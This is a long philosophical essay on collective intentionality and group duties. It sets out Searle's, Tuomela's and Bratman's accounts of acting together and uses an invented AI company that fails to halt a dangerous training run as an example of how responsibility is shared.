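# Collective intentionality and whether organisations can hold safety obligations

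## What it means to say that a group intends or owes something

Collective intentionality is the capacity of several minds to be directed together at the same goal, fact or value. It includes shared intentions, beliefs and emotions, as well as joint attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) gives the examples of people who raise a child together or cheer for the same team. Philosophers also use the idea to make sense of statements about organisations, such as that a company intends to build a factory or that a manufacturer owes its customers a safe product. Such statements are common in law and politics, but it is not obvious what makes them true.

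Tarn, an invented company, trains large AI models. In its safety policy, Tarn promises to halt a training run if tests show that the model has a dangerous capability and the safeguards are inadequate. Tarn's staff run the tests and assess the safeguards, and a government regulator receives the results. One week the tests show that the model can break into a power grid's control systems with little human help, and the staff find the safeguards inadequate. The run continues. The policy does not name a person who must stop it, and no employee could keep it stopped alone. If an engineer stopped the run, someone else could restart it, and a chief executive who ordered a halt would need engineers to carry it out.

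Most people would say that Tarn had the duty to halt the run. But Tarn can stop a run only through its employees, so anyone who says this has to explain what the company's duty adds to theirs. Perhaps each engineer had the duty, though none of them could have carried it out alone. Perhaps the engineers had it together, or the regulator had it because it had seen the results. Or perhaps Tarn, its staff and the regulator shared the duty, although they have no forum for making joint decisions.

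### "We did it" and "each of us did it"

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the property mental states have of being about something. An engineer's belief that the tests are reliable, for example, is about the tests. Despite the similar name, an intention is only one of many such states, which also include beliefs and fears. To intend something is to have settled on doing it, and the intention then guides what one does. An engineer who intends to halt the run looks up the shutdown procedure, which she might not do if she only wished the run would stop.

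Sentences about intention and action become ambiguous when their subject is plural. *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* (Ludwig 2007) gives the example "We sang the national anthem", which can mean that each of us sang it, perhaps in different towns on different days (the distributive reading), or that we sang it together (the collective reading). The collective reading implies the distributive one, but not the reverse. The same holds for plans. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you and I each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow and know about each other's plan, but we still do not intend to visit it together.

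Singing is a slightly unusual example, because one person can sing a whole anthem. Nobody at Tarn can halt a run alone, so "The engineers halted the run" would be false on the distributive reading but could still be true on the collective one.

Sentences about duty have the same two readings. Each member of staff can comply alone with "Tarn's staff must report test results honestly", but not with "Tarn's staff must halt the run". A reader who takes the second sentence distributively will either accuse each engineer of failing to do the impossible or decide that nobody had to do anything, and the speaker can't have meant either.

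### Two claims that pull against each other

An I-intention is the intention a person has when acting on their own account. A we-intention is the intention a person has when taking part in something a group does together. Despite its name, a we-intention belongs to a person, not to a group. If Tarn's engineers intend together to halt the run, each of them has a we-intention.

According to the irreducibility claim, collective intentions are not a sum of I-intentions, even when the individuals also have beliefs about one another. The two Taj Mahal visitors have both the I-intentions and the beliefs, but they do not intend to go together.

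The individual ownership claim is that every intention belongs to some individual mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several grounds for it. One is that intentions are features of brains, and cooperation does not join several brains into one. Another is that whether my intention is collective depends only on what goes on inside my own mind. People who think of intentions as commitments argue instead that only my own intention can commit me to act, and that yours gives me a reason to act only through what I believe or want.

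Each claim is plausible on its own. Suppose three engineers intend together to halt the run, and we list all the intentions involved. The ownership claim implies that every intention on the list belongs to one of the engineers. The irreducibility claim implies that no list of I-intentions adds up to what the three intend together, even if we include their beliefs about one another. Perhaps, then, some of the listed intentions are of a special kind. Perhaps they are ordinary in kind but have an unusual content, and are connected in ways the list leaves out. Or perhaps the list is missing an intention that belongs to the group, in which case the ownership claim looks false.

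Wilfrid Sellars, the American philosopher whose notion of a we-intention is the starting point for most later writers, approached the difficulty by asking what a person can intend. People can intend only what they take to be at least partly up to them. An engineer who intends that *we* halt the run seems to intend her colleagues' actions as well as her own, and those are up to the colleagues. Sellars thought that intending to influence them would not solve this, because people can influence sticks and stones too, and someone who manages colleagues that way is not sharing anything with them. In his later work he made the we-intention conditional: each of us shall do the thing, if it is up to him or her. This limits each person's intention to what is up to that person, but it leaves open how two engineers' we-intentions must be related for them to intend something *together*.

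Most philosophers in this debate accept some version of both claims and adjust them until they fit. How much adjustment they need depends on what counts as an I-intention. Ludwig points out that if the term covers anything a person can report with the words "I intend", including "I intend that we halt the run", the irreducibility claim is very strong. If it covers only the intentions people have when they act alone, the claim is weaker, and Ludwig can accept it while holding that we-intentions need no concepts beyond those needed for individual action. Two people can therefore both accept the irreducibility claim and still disagree about most of its substance.

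### Heads, agents and duties

People often treat three separate questions about what a group intends or owes as one: what mental states people have when they act together, whether the group itself is an agent with its own beliefs and aims, and whether the group can have a duty.

Ludwig explains why it is easy to move from saying "we intend" to thinking that the group itself intends. "I intend to sing" and "We intend to sing" differ only in their subject. "I" refers to the one who intends, so by analogy "we" seems to refer to an intender too, the group. Ludwig resists the analogy. He sees no reason to believe that a further conscious mind appears when individuals who want to cooperate fit their intentions to a common purpose.

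A blunter objection is that, for organisations, "Tarn believes the safeguards are inadequate" is a useful fiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* offers two replies. The first is that people hold tobacco companies literally responsible, and could not hold them responsible for an act unless the companies had intended it. Requiring intention goes too far, at least in law, since companies have to pay for plenty of harm that nobody intended. The second is that people predict and explain what organisations do by ascribing beliefs and aims to them, and it would be odd if this worked so well when the ascriptions were false. That is some evidence that the ascriptions are true, though the article grants that false theories sometimes have explanatory power.

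One could also read the sentence as a literally true claim about Tarn's members. On the simple summative account, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members believe it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects with the case of a philosophy department whose members all privately think eating meat is immoral but keep quiet because they fear how colleagues and students would react. Few people would say that the department holds this view. A more complex version of the account also requires it to be common knowledge among the members that most of them hold the belief. Against this, Gilbert imagines a company whose dress code committee and phone committee have the same members. All the members think spandex is unsuitable for the office, and they all know that the others think so. The dress code committee may well have a view on spandex while the phone committee has none,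 and the members' beliefs cannot explain the difference.

Summative accounts also fail when a group seems to hold a view that none of its members hold. Politicians under pressure from voters may pass a ban that none of them personally favours, and people would still ascribe the view behind the ban to the group. Angelo Corlett has defended the simple account against some of these examples, but most theorists side with Gilbert. If she is right, a survey of Tarn's staff would not settle what Tarn believes, but it does not follow that Tarn has a mind. A group agent is a group whose decision procedure gives it beliefs and aims that it acts on and keeps consistent. Whether Tarn is one depends on how its procedures work.

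An answer to the second question does not settle the third either. Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, describes five strangers who act together to save a driver's life after a car accident. Two secure the road, one calls the police and an ambulance, and the other two pull the driver from the wreck and give first aid. The five are an unorganised group, meaning that they have no common decision procedure, so Schwenkenbecher does not count them as an agent. She holds that only agents can have duties, so the group had no duty to save the driver. She also holds that "ought" implies "can", so no stranger had that duty individually, since none of them could have saved the driver alone. She concludes that the five individuals held the duty *jointly*, and that if they had stood and watched, each of them would have been to blame, not the group.

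A joint duty may not be a third kind of duty, distinct from five individual duties to help. The example is still useful because the people in it act together without forming a group agent, and neither "the group" nor "each of them" describes well who is required to act.

### Duty, responsibility and law

Schwenkenbecher complains, with reason, that writers on the morality of groups often fail to separate duty from responsibility. A duty, or obligation, is a requirement to do something in future, while responsibility concerns praise or blame for what somebody did or failed to do. When the bad results arrive at Tarn on Monday, the question is who must halt the run. By Friday the run is still going and the question is who deserves blame, which need not have the same answer. An engineer may have had a duty to help halt the run but deserve no blame for failing, because her manager hid the results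 from her. Everyday English blurs the distinction, since "she is responsible for safety" usually describes a duty. Some theorists deliberately keep a forward-looking sense of "responsibility". Schwenkenbecher notes that Young, for example, takes responsibility in this sense to be more concerned with outcomes than duty is, and to leave more discretion about how to reach them.

A safety duty is a duty to prevent or limit serious harm from a system one builds, runs or supervises. It may be moral, legal or both. Legal duties come from statutes, contracts and the orders of regulators. A legislature can give Tarn a duty to halt by passing a law that applies to companies, and this requires no theory of group minds. Moral duties can exist without such a law. If no law requires Tarn to keep to its policy, continuing to train may be legal and may still be wrong. But anyone who says it is wrong has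 to explain what makes Tarn, beyond being a registered company, capable of having moral duties.

### Where the "we" goes

The dispute predates the term "collective intentionality". In 1895 the French sociologist Émile Durkheim wrote that the cause of a social fact lies in earlier social facts and not in the states of individual consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* contrasts this statement with the work of Max Weber in Germany. Weber did not object to talk of companies' plans and actions, and he accepted that lawyers may have to treat companies as bearers of rights and duties. But he insisted that, for sociology, only individuals act, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* explains, only individuals have the motives that make an action intelligible. Sellars, writing from the 1960s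 to 1980, placed we-intentions in individuals but gave them a shared point of view. Olen and Turner (2015), in *Durkheim, Sellars, and the Origins of Collective Intentionality*, trace one of his central ideas back to Durkheim, namely that a person's collective and individual intentions can conflict. For example, an engineer might we-intend to halt the run but privately intend to finish it and collect her bonus. The term "collective intentionality" got its current meaning in 1990 from John Searle's paper *Collective Intentions and Actions*. Searle proposed that "we intend" is basic and cannot be analysed in terms of "I intend", and remarked that most of the writers he had read on the subject denied this. Few philosophers now defend a straightforward reduction, and they argue instead about what exactly is collective in a collective intention.

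The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts accounts of collective intentionality by three features that every intention has: its content (what it is about), its mode (what makes it an intention rather than, say, a fear or a belief) and its subject (whoever has it).

Content accounts put the "we" into what each person intends. For Michael Bratman, the leading defender of this approach, an engineer at Tarn has an ordinary intention with an unusual object, *that we halt the run*. Mode accounts put the "we" into how each person intends it, so the engineer intends the joint action in a special way, as one of a group. Sellars, Searle and the Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela hold accounts of this kind. Subject accounts treat the "we" as the bearer of the intention. Gilbert holds that people who jointly commit themselves to doing something as a body make up a "plural subject", which can intend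 and believe. Philip Pettit asks instead whether a group can meet the general conditions of agency, and thinks that some groups can if they keep their collective judgements consistent.

The boundaries between these accounts are not sharp. Searle describes each individual as having an intention of the form "We intend that we perform act A". Ludwig finds this unclear because no individual is the "we" who is supposed to be intending. He suggests reading it as "I intend that we perform act A", which appears to be a content account. Tuomela holds that groups can have intentions but are agents only in a metaphorical sense.

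The choice of account affects what would count as evidence about Tarn. On a content or mode account, an investigator who wants to know whether the engineers intended together to halt the run has to find out what they had in mind. On Pettit's account, an investigator who asks what Tarn itself intended might learn more from its meeting minutes and decision-making rules than from the engineers' private thoughts.

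## Searle's case that "we intend" is basic

In his book *Intentionality* (1983), John Searle set out a theory of what goes on in one person's mind when that person acts on purpose. In his 1990 paper, he tried to extend the theory to people who act together. He had an intuition that "we intend" is basic, and he wanted to know whether it was right and whether it fit his earlier theory.

Searle's first piece of evidence is a comparison of two scenes in a park. In the first, people are sitting on the grass when it starts to rain, and they all run to a shelter in the middle. Each intends to reach the shelter, whatever the others intend or do. In the second, the runners are dancers in an outdoor ballet whose choreography has them converge on a single point. Their movements may be identical in both scenes, but only the dancers are doing something together. Ludwig reasons that the difference must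 therefore lie in what the individuals intend, and perhaps in their other attitudes.

The dancers presumably believe things that the people in the rain do not. Each dancer knows the choreography, expects the others to follow it and knows that they expect the same of her. Someone who thinks we-intentions are built out of I-intentions can therefore accept everything Searle says about the park and hold that dancing together consists of each dancer's intention to run to the spot, plus those beliefs. To rule out this view, Searle needed a case in which people have the beliefs and still do nothing together.

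### A business school full of egoists

His target was an analysis that Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller had published in 1988, which he thought the best of its kind. Gold and Harbour (2012), in *Cognitive Primitives of Collective Intentions*, give its core for a group of two. Suppose that halting the run at Tarn takes two engineers, one to stop the training job and one to disable the automatic restart. The first engineer has a we-intention to halt the run if:

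1. she intends to stop the job;
2. she believes that her colleague will disable the restart;
3. she believes that he believes that she will stop the job, and so on through further layers of belief about belief.

The same conditions apply to her colleague with the roles swapped. Everything on the list is an ordinary intention or belief of one person, so if the list were complete, we-intentions would not be a distinct kind of intention.

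Searle's counterexample is a class of business students who have learned Adam Smith's theory of the hidden hand. Each believes that the best way to help humanity is to pursue his own selfish interest. Each therefore intends to do his part toward helping humanity by being selfish and cooperating with nobody. They all believe that the others have the same intention and will succeed in it, and they know this about one another. So each student has the required intention and beliefs, but because none of them intends to cooperate, they don't intend to help humanity *together*.

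Searle thinks the three conditions fail because the notion of a we-intention implies cooperation, which they don't mention. His example is far-fetched, but similar cases are easy to construct. The heads of five rival AI companies might each think that fierce competition is the quickest route to safe systems, intend to contribute by competing, and know that the other four think likewise. We wouldn't conclude that the five intend together to make AI safe. Gold and Harbour add that the conditions hold whenever each person's action is the best response to correct beliefs about what everyone else will do, which often happens among people with no common purpose.

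Tuomela replied that Searle had read the three conditions too narrowly. He and Miller meant them to apply only where people are already engaged in a joint social action, and the graduates are not. He also denied ever offering a reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 2005 description of the analysis as "meant to elucidate the irreducible notion of we-intention". In *Response to Kirk Ludwig's paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning*, he likewise holds that having an attitude as a group member cannot be reduced to having it as a private person.

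This does deal with the graduates, but anyone who applies the conditions must first know which actions are joint, and that is what a reduction was supposed to explain. Critics have therefore accused Tuomela of circularity. He replies that the circle is harmless, since he wants to describe the parts of a complex whole, not assemble it from independent pieces. If so, he and Searle disagree much less than Searle's attack suggests, and the graduates example refutes a position that Tuomela does not hold.

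They don't refute every possible reduction either. Zaibert (2003), in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, points out that Searle offered one counterexample to one analysis, though Searle had written elsewhere that a single counterexample cannot refute a philosophical thesis. Searle admitted in his own paper that he had not shown that no reduction could ever succeed. In later writings he also argued that nobody could hold the endless layers of belief about belief in the third condition ("my poor brain will not carry that many beliefs"). That argument is weaker, because an engineer can be disposed to agree to each further layer when it is spelled out, without having gone through them all beforehand. The irreducibility claim therefore rests mainly on the difficulty of adding cooperation to a list of I-intentions and beliefs without presupposing it. This difficulty is a good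 reason to suspect that reduction fails, but it doesn't prove it.

### No group mind, and no need for company

Searle held that we-intentions belong to individuals, even though they are not built out of I-intentions. He set two constraints on any acceptable account, which rule out the view that they belong to somebody else.

Searle's first constraint is that society consists of nothing but individuals, so there is no group mind or group consciousness. This is a strong form of the individual ownership claim, and Searle dismissed the group mind as "a perfectly dreadful metaphysical excrescence". His second constraint is that a person's intentions must have the same structure whether that person is right about the world or badly mistaken. This is plausible for I-intentions. An engineer who reaches for an emergency switch still intends to press it, even if somebody removed it last night and she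 has not noticed.

Searle applied the second constraint to we-intentions too. In a standard thought experiment, a brain floats in a vat while a computer feeds it the signals it would get from a normal life. Searle held that such a brain could have we-intentions. Its thought "we are halting the run" could have the same structure as an engineer's, even though it has no colleagues or hands and there is no run to halt.

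Searle accepted that this is odd. Besides failing to do what it intends, which is the usual kind of mistake, the brain is wrong to suppose that its intention is collective at all. He conceded that this conflicts with Descartes' assumption that people cannot be mistaken about their own intentions. But he thought this a minor problem because the assumption is false: people deceive themselves about their motives and mistake infatuation for love.

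Given both constraints, Searle holds that each participant has a complete we-intention in his or her own head. His example is an American football player who blocks an opponent as part of his team's pass play. The player intends that *we* execute the play and, as part of that, intends to block. His teammates have their own intentions about the same play, and the team has no further intention beyond those of its players.

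### How to make hollandaise

Searle still had to explain how a we-intention in one person's head makes that person's arms move. In his example, Jones stirs while Smith slowly pours in the ingredients, and together they make a hollandaise sauce.

Searle approaches collective intention through the case of one person firing a gun. He finds the content of an intention by asking what would have to happen for the person to carry it out. If John intends to fire a gun by pulling the trigger, his intention has to cause the trigger to move, and that has to cause the gun to fire. It isn't enough that the trigger moves and the gun goes off, because that could happen by accident while John is looking in a drawer for scissors. The intention therefore refers to itself as a cause. Searle calls this sort of intention, which guides an action as it happens, an intention-in-action.

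For Jones he considered four analyses, and he rejected the first three.

The first option gives Jones a collective intention that causes the stirring, which causes the mixing. Searle called this "collectivist or socialist". He objected that it leaves out Jones's own contribution, because the sauce won't get mixed unless Jones personally intends to do something.

The "capitalist or individualist" option gives Jones only an individual intention with the same effects. But Jones might have that intention if he noticed Smith pouring and took the chance to stir, while Smith paid no attention to him. Each would then be exploiting what the other was doing rather than intentionally making the sauce together.

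The third analysis combines the two. Jones has a collective intention, and its content is that it cause him to have an individual one. Searle thought this got the relation wrong, because a cook who intends that they make the sauce may form further intentions as a result, but forming them isn't part of what he intends. In the gun example, likewise, John has a single complex intention, to fire the gun *by means of* pulling the trigger, rather than separate intentions to fire and to pull.

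Searle therefore arrived at his final formula, in which Jones's intention is of the type "collective B by means of singular A". Its content is that this intention causes A, the stirring, which causes B, the mixing. The collective B is the result, something *we* do, and the singular A is Jones's own action, something *I* do. "By means of" is the relation between pulling a trigger and firing a gun. Jones could say, "we are making the sauce by means of my stirring". Smith's intention has the same B but a different A, pouring. An engineer at Tarn could likewise intend that we halt the run by means of my disabling the restart.

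Searle's notation puts the content of an intention inside brackets and the phrase "collective B by means of singular A" outside them. The phrase describes the kind of intention Jones has rather than its content, which makes Searle's theory a mode account. Ludwig explains that the position matters because, if the content were merely that a singular stirring causes a collective mixing, two opportunistic cooks could both have an intention with that content.

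Some joint actions don't fit the pattern of cause and effect. When a pianist and a violinist perform a duet, the pianist's playing is part of the duet rather than a cause of it. In *Making the Social World* (2010), Searle added a second relation for such cases, "by way of". He had written in 1990 that he was not sure the formula itself was right, only that it seemed better than the other three.

### Is there a special way of intending?

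Zaibert thinks the formula contains no collective intention at all. When the gun case is written in the same notation, it differs from the cooks' case only in that the cooks' result is labelled "collective". Nobody doubts that collective actions exist, such as two people making a sauce, but Searle was supposed to be analysing collective *intentions*. According to Zaibert, he produced a complex individual intention directed at a collective result.

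Searle can reply that a we-intention is meant to be an individual's intention, so finding an individual intention in the formula is not a problem for his view. Ludwig even counts the similarity to the gun case as an advantage. If we-intentions had nothing in common with other intentions, calling them basic would only label the problem. The formula gives both kinds of intention a common structure, with a single difference between them. But that difference depends on the word "collective", which Searle doesn't define. He would presumably say that a basic notion can't be defined in other terms.

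Zaibert also imagines that Jones fails to stir, but a wobbly table and a gust through the kitchen window mix the sauce by chance. Smith is probably satisfied. Zaibert takes this as a sign that Smith may only have had a wish or a belief about the sauce, because a we-intention to make it would have required Smith and Jones to bring it about in the right way. But people are often pleased with an outcome even though their plan for getting it failed, so Smith's satisfaction is weaker evidence than Zaibert thinks.

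Ludwig himself doubts that there is a special mode of intending. Suppose you are pushing a car and a stranger comes to help. You now believe the stranger is pushing with you, you accept the help, and you intend to push the car together. Ludwig finds it implausible that you have also switched to a different way of intending. Deciding whether to join in with others also doesn't seem to be a different sort of deliberation from deciding what to do alone, so one would expect both to end in the same sort of intention. Searle could answer that the example begs the question, since Ludwig agrees that something about your intention changes when the stranger arrives, and they disagree about whether that change belongs to the content or the mode. Most people's position is roughly that nobody can tell which by introspection.

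Language offers some evidence on whether we-intentions are basic. We usually have different verbs for mental states that differ in kind, such as fear and belief, but we use "intend" in both "I intend" and "we intend". Ludwig treats this only as a reason to pause. Gold and Harbour go further, comparing the structure of pronouns and vocabularies across languages, and conclude that "we" is not a basic concept but a compound of "I" and the notion of a group. They also find no linguistic evidence for we-intentions as a basic category, and see no independent reason why languages could not have marked them. They present their case as plausible rather than proven. Searle can reasonably answer that a capacity older than language need not have affected grammar, since he thinks collective intentionality is biologically basic and present in hyenas that hunt as a pack.

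Salice (2015), in *There are No Primitive We-Intentions*, attacks the formula at an earlier step. Searle's account of the cooks depends on his account of the gun, where "B by means of A" is supposed to pick out a distinct type of intention. Salice denies that it does. A practised chef may think of herself simply as making mayonnaise, while a beginner thinks of each movement by which he makes it. On Salice's view, they differ in how they identify what they are doing, not in the kind of mental state they have. And if "by means of" creates a new kind of intention, it is hard to see why we should not add another kind for doing one's duty by means of saving a life. Without a distinct "by means of" type, there is nothing for the word "collective" to modify. Salice argues that only a bundle of mental states remains, all in the first person singular.

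The best defence, which Salice mentions, is that a simple intention-in-action can only be about a bodily movement. An intention to make a sauce would then always differ in kind from an intention to move one's arm. But Searle gives examples of intentions-in-action that are about more than bodily movements. The restriction is also doubtful, because a blind man who explores a pavement with his cane intends to tap the ground, not to move his wrist. Salice's argument therefore seriously weakens the formula, but it does less to weaken the intuition behind it, because someone could give up Searle's notation and still hold that "we intend" is basic.

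### Three strangers and a bridge

Even if the formula describes a real kind of intention, Ludwig doubts that people who all have it must be acting together. He imagines Jules, Jim and Jill, inmates of widely separated institutions for the criminally insane. By coincidence, each dreams that an angel orders him or her to help blow up the Golden Gate Bridge. Jules is to plant explosives at the north tower, Jim at the south tower and Jill in the middle of the span. Each believes that there are partners, whose names must stay secret in case of capture. They escape, set their charges without ever meeting, and happen to detonate them at about the same time, destroying the bridge.

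Each of them intended that *we* destroy the bridge by means of *my* explosives, and their intentions match as well as those of the two cooks. But the three did not intentionally destroy it together. None of them knew that the others existed, and their belief that they had partners came from a dream and was true by luck.

Searle could say that his formula describes what each participant has in mind and was never meant to be sufficient for a joint action. If someone intends a death and then causes it by an unrelated accident, we don't say that he killed intentionally, and something similar has gone wrong at the bridge. A defender of Searle might therefore require the participants' we-intentions to depend on one another in the right way, for instance because they have communicated. This repair is sensible, but it relies on facts about how the participants are connected, which a description of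 each participant's mind separately would leave out.

Ludwig also returns to the opportunistic cooks, each of whom expects that the two of them will mix the sauce and uses his own action as a means to that end. Each therefore seems to have an intention of the "collective B by means of singular A" type. Searle can exclude them by insisting that "collective" means cooperative, but the formula then presupposes the notion of cooperation it was supposed to clarify. Another objection is that, as Ludwig reads the notation, nobody can have the intention unless there is a real A and a real B, so a brain in a vat could not have it. He suspects he may have misread Searle here. He does not regard any of his objections as decisive, but because of them he looks for the difference in the content of intentions instead.

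### What has to hold between people

Anthonie Meijers, Hans Bernhard Schmid and Zaibert trace these difficulties to the second constraint. They argue that by confining collective intentionality to individual minds, Searle leaves out the relations between people that make an intention shared.

Schmid (2009), in *Overcoming the 'Cartesian Brainwash'*, imagines Ann and Beth looking at Matisse's *Dance* together in a museum. An evil scientist anaesthetises Ann, puts her brain in a vat and gives her the illusion of still looking at the painting with Beth, who has run off for help. Ann's intention seems unchanged to her, but she no longer shares it with Beth. So far Searle could explain this, because Beth now intends something else. Then the scientist catches Beth, wipes her memory of the attack and puts her brain in a second vat with a matching illusion. Both women again think they are looking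 at the painting together. If matching we-intentions were enough for a shared intention, the women would have started sharing one the moment the second illusion began, which Schmid rightly finds absurd.

Meijers, as Schmid reports him, thinks that the missing relation is an agreement, which gives each party obligations and a right to rebuke the other for not doing her part. It may seem to Ann in her vat that she has an agreement with Beth when she has none. Schmid accepts that a relation is needed but doubts that it has to involve obligations. Ann and Beth might be Sunday regulars who have come to think of their visits as something they do together, although either may stay away without owing the other an explanation. It would still matter whether Ann really shared the visit or only believed she did. Wilby (2012), in *Subject, Mode and Content in "We-Intentions"*, more radically proposes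 a single mental state that by its nature has two or more subjects.

Searle replied that someone can have a collective intention even if no collective fits it. He can separate a we-intention, which one person can have by mistake, from a *shared* intention, which takes at least two people who are suitably related. This is a good answer to the charge that he has contradicted himself. Ann may have a we-intention in her vat, just as someone can sincerely promise something to a person who turns out not to exist. But Searle said little about what the suitable relation is. By 2010 he seems to have accepted that each participant's intention represents the others as fellow intenders, but this doesn't explain the relation, since Ann in her vat represents Beth that way too.

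At Tarn, this is the difference between engineers who have discussed halting the run and engineers who each imagine, without asking, that the others are ready to act. Searle's account allows both groups to have we-intentions, but only engineers in the first group can reasonably rely on one another to disable the restart.

### From "we intend" to a collective that intends

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle treated collective intentionality as the main link between the physical world and society, and as irreducible in all its forms. Salice reports that in the later *Making the Social World*, Searle no longer regarded the collective recognition of institutions as basic, because recognising something together does not require cooperation. An employee who resents Tarn's chief executive and wants no common project with her may still recognise that she is the chief executive.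 The employee's colleagues recognise it too, and they all know that the others do. Since this recognition does not require cooperation, Searle loses his main reason for denying that individual attitudes, together with beliefs about other people's attitudes, could be enough for it.

This narrows the irreducibility claim considerably. It still covers engineers working together to halt a run, but no longer covers, as such, the general acceptance that gives a company or a regulator its standing. The later Searle therefore doesn't support the argument that Tarn is something over and above individuals on the ground that it exists through irreducibly collective attitudes.

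Searle's earlier view would not have helped them much either. Suppose he was right about everything in 1990, and all forty engineers on Tarn's training team have an irreducible we-intention to halt the run. Then forty people have that intention, and Tarn is not a forty-first. The irreducibility claim describes the kind of intention each engineer has, but does not establish whether anyone besides the engineers has intentions. Searle did allow that collectives exist, but in his view "collective intentionality gives rise to the collective, and not the other way around". The engineers' intentions make them a team without giving the team a mind.

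So Searle's claim that "we intend" is basic does not show that Tarn had a duty to halt the run. If a duty requires an agent to bear it, his account supplies forty candidates, all of them human. Anyone who thinks the duty belonged to Tarn itself needs a separate argument that a company can have beliefs and aims. According to Ludwig, Searle also accepts that a state is mental only if it is conscious or disposes its owner to have conscious states. If that principle is true and companies are not conscious, Tarn has no beliefs or aims of its own, however well its committees work. Defenders of group agents therefore have to reject the principle, at least for the beliefs and aims that matter to duty.

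## Accounts that build acting together from individual intentions

Searle did not define "collective" and said little about how people's we-intentions must be related for those people to share an intention. Michael Bratman tries to fill both gaps using only ordinary intentions, like those a person has when planning her own week.

In *Routledge Lecture*, Bratman (2014) starts from what intentions do in one person's life. A woman who intends to paint her house has settled the matter and doesn't keep reconsidering it. She has to find the means, such as paint and a ladder, and she rules out anything that would conflict with the job. Bratman thinks a shared intention plays a similar role between people. It coordinates their actions and plans, and gives them a framework for bargaining when they disagree about how to proceed. He looks for a pattern of individual intentions that would play this role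 as long as each person keeps their own plans consistent and complete. He calls the whole pattern a "shared intention", so a shared intention is not in any one person's mind.

### Two engineers run a test

Suppose that two engineers at Tarn, Ines and Omar, want to find out whether a new model can break into a power grid. Ines will build a simulated control network, and Omar will set the model to work on it and score the result. Let J stand for any joint action, in this case running the test. Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, sets out Bratman's conditions for a shared intention to J, which for Ines and Omar come to this:

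1. Ines intends that they J, and Omar intends that they J.
2. Each intends that they J because of both of those intentions, and in accordance with subplans that mesh.
3. All this is common knowledge between them: each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Each of them intends the whole test, not just a share of it. Shapiro explains why with the example of a dinner that he and his wife cook. If he intended only to make the side dish and she intended only to bake a cake, neither would be under any pressure to cook the main course. Similarly, somebody has to reset the simulated network between attempts. If Ines intended only to build the network and Omar only to run the model, neither plan would be missing a step. Because each intends that *they* run the test, the resetting is missing from both plans, and each has a reason to make sure it gets done. For the same reason, each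 will normally help if the other gets stuck.

This isn't enough, because a person can intend that "we" do something regardless of what the other person intends. Bratman's example is a gangster who intends that you and he go to San Francisco together, by throwing you into the boot of his car. Ines could do something similar by telling Omar that he is installing a routine update when he is really launching the model against her network. The condition that each intends the test to come about *because of* both intentions rules out such cases.

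The requirement that subplans mesh deals with a subtler trick. Omar plans to count a partial break-in as a failure of the safeguards, but Ines wants to count only complete ones, so she quietly edits his scoring script. Both intended to run the test, and they do run it, but not as Omar planned. Subplans mesh only if they can all be carried out together. They don't have to mesh at the start. Ines and Omar can share an intention while still arguing about the scoring, provided each intends to settle the argument rather than bypass the other.

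They also don't need the same reasons. Ines may want to know whether the model is dangerous, while Omar wants to finish the test before his holiday.

Bratman holds that people who share an intention act on it together only if they respond to each other as they go along, as two people singing a duet do. He contrasts this with "prepackaged cooperation", in which each singer comes in at a set time by looking at a watch. If Ines and Omar plan the test together but then work through separate checklists without paying attention to each other, the planning is a shared activity but the testing isn't. A lot of office work would not count as shared activity by this standard.

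Bratman presents his conditions as sufficient for sharing an intention, which leaves room for other ways of sharing one. This weakens several criticisms. Ludwig, for example, argues that participants need not believe that the others will do their parts. He imagines two thieves who have agreed to stick to a cover story if the police catch them. Under interrogation, each comes to think that the other will probably confess, but each keeps to the story anyway. Intuitively, they have frustrated the police together, though neither knew that the other still intended to. *Is collective intentionality really primitive?* raises the related complaint that Bratman's account over-intellectualises acting together by putting too heavy a cognitive burden on the participants. Both points count against treating the conditions as necessary, but they don't show that Ines and Omar, who meet the conditions, fail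 to share an intention.

### Can Ines intend what Omar will do?

The philosopher David Velleman raised a more serious difficulty, which is that the account calls for "more discretion than there is to go around". To intend something is to settle that it will happen. If Ines has settled that the two of them will run the test, Omar seems to have nothing left to decide, and if it is still up to Omar, she hasn't settled it. Yet the account requires both of them to have settled it.

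Bratman replies that one person can settle a matter through another person's free decision. Ines can be confident that if she intends that they run the test, Omar will take this as a decisive reason to intend it too, and Omar can be just as confident about her. Each intention then lasts only as long as the other does, and each settles the matter partly by supporting the other. Two people's intentions can depend on each other in this way, for example, because neither wants to go ahead alone (Bratman cites Romeo and Juliet), because neither can, as when people move a piano, or because they have given each other assurances.

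The reply relies on a distinction between intending *to* do something and intending *that* something happen. Sellars doubted that the distinction helps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that intending that something be the case is a practical commitment only because it amounts to intending to *make* it the case. Ludwig gives a similar analysis but doesn't see this as a problem. If I intend that Sue not drink too much at my party, I have to do something, such as hiding the bottles when her glass is empty. I need only a reasonable chance of making a difference, not the power to determine what Sue does.

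But hiding bottles from Sue is a way of managing her, and Sellars worried that managing people is not sharing anything with them. Bratman's other conditions help answer this worry. Ines intends that the test come about through Omar's own intention and in accordance with plans that he can carry out too, and nobody has that attitude toward someone they are merely managing. Bratman's reply is more convincing than the objection, but it has a drawback. If Ines can't predict what Omar will do, she can't yet intend that they run the test and can only intend to ask him.

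### Does "we J" already contain the "we"?

In Bratman's conditions, each person intends "that we J". If "we J" means that we J *together*, in the full cooperative sense, then he has explained acting together in terms of intentions to act together.

His answer is to read "we J" in a weaker sense that doesn't imply cooperation. Shapiro notes that if he said of himself and a neighbour "we cooked dinner yesterday", a listener wouldn't know whether they had cooked together or in separate kitchens. Many descriptions of action are neutral in this way. Ines and Omar each intend that they run the test, in a sense that would also cover the case in which she tricks him. The cooperation comes from the way their intentions refer to each other and from their commitment to subplans that mesh.

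This works well for running a test or painting a house. It works less well for holding a conversation, which is one of Bratman's examples, because it is hard to say what the uncooperative version of a conversation is. He claims only that the thin reading is available in the basic case, so he may have to build the harder cases from simpler ones.

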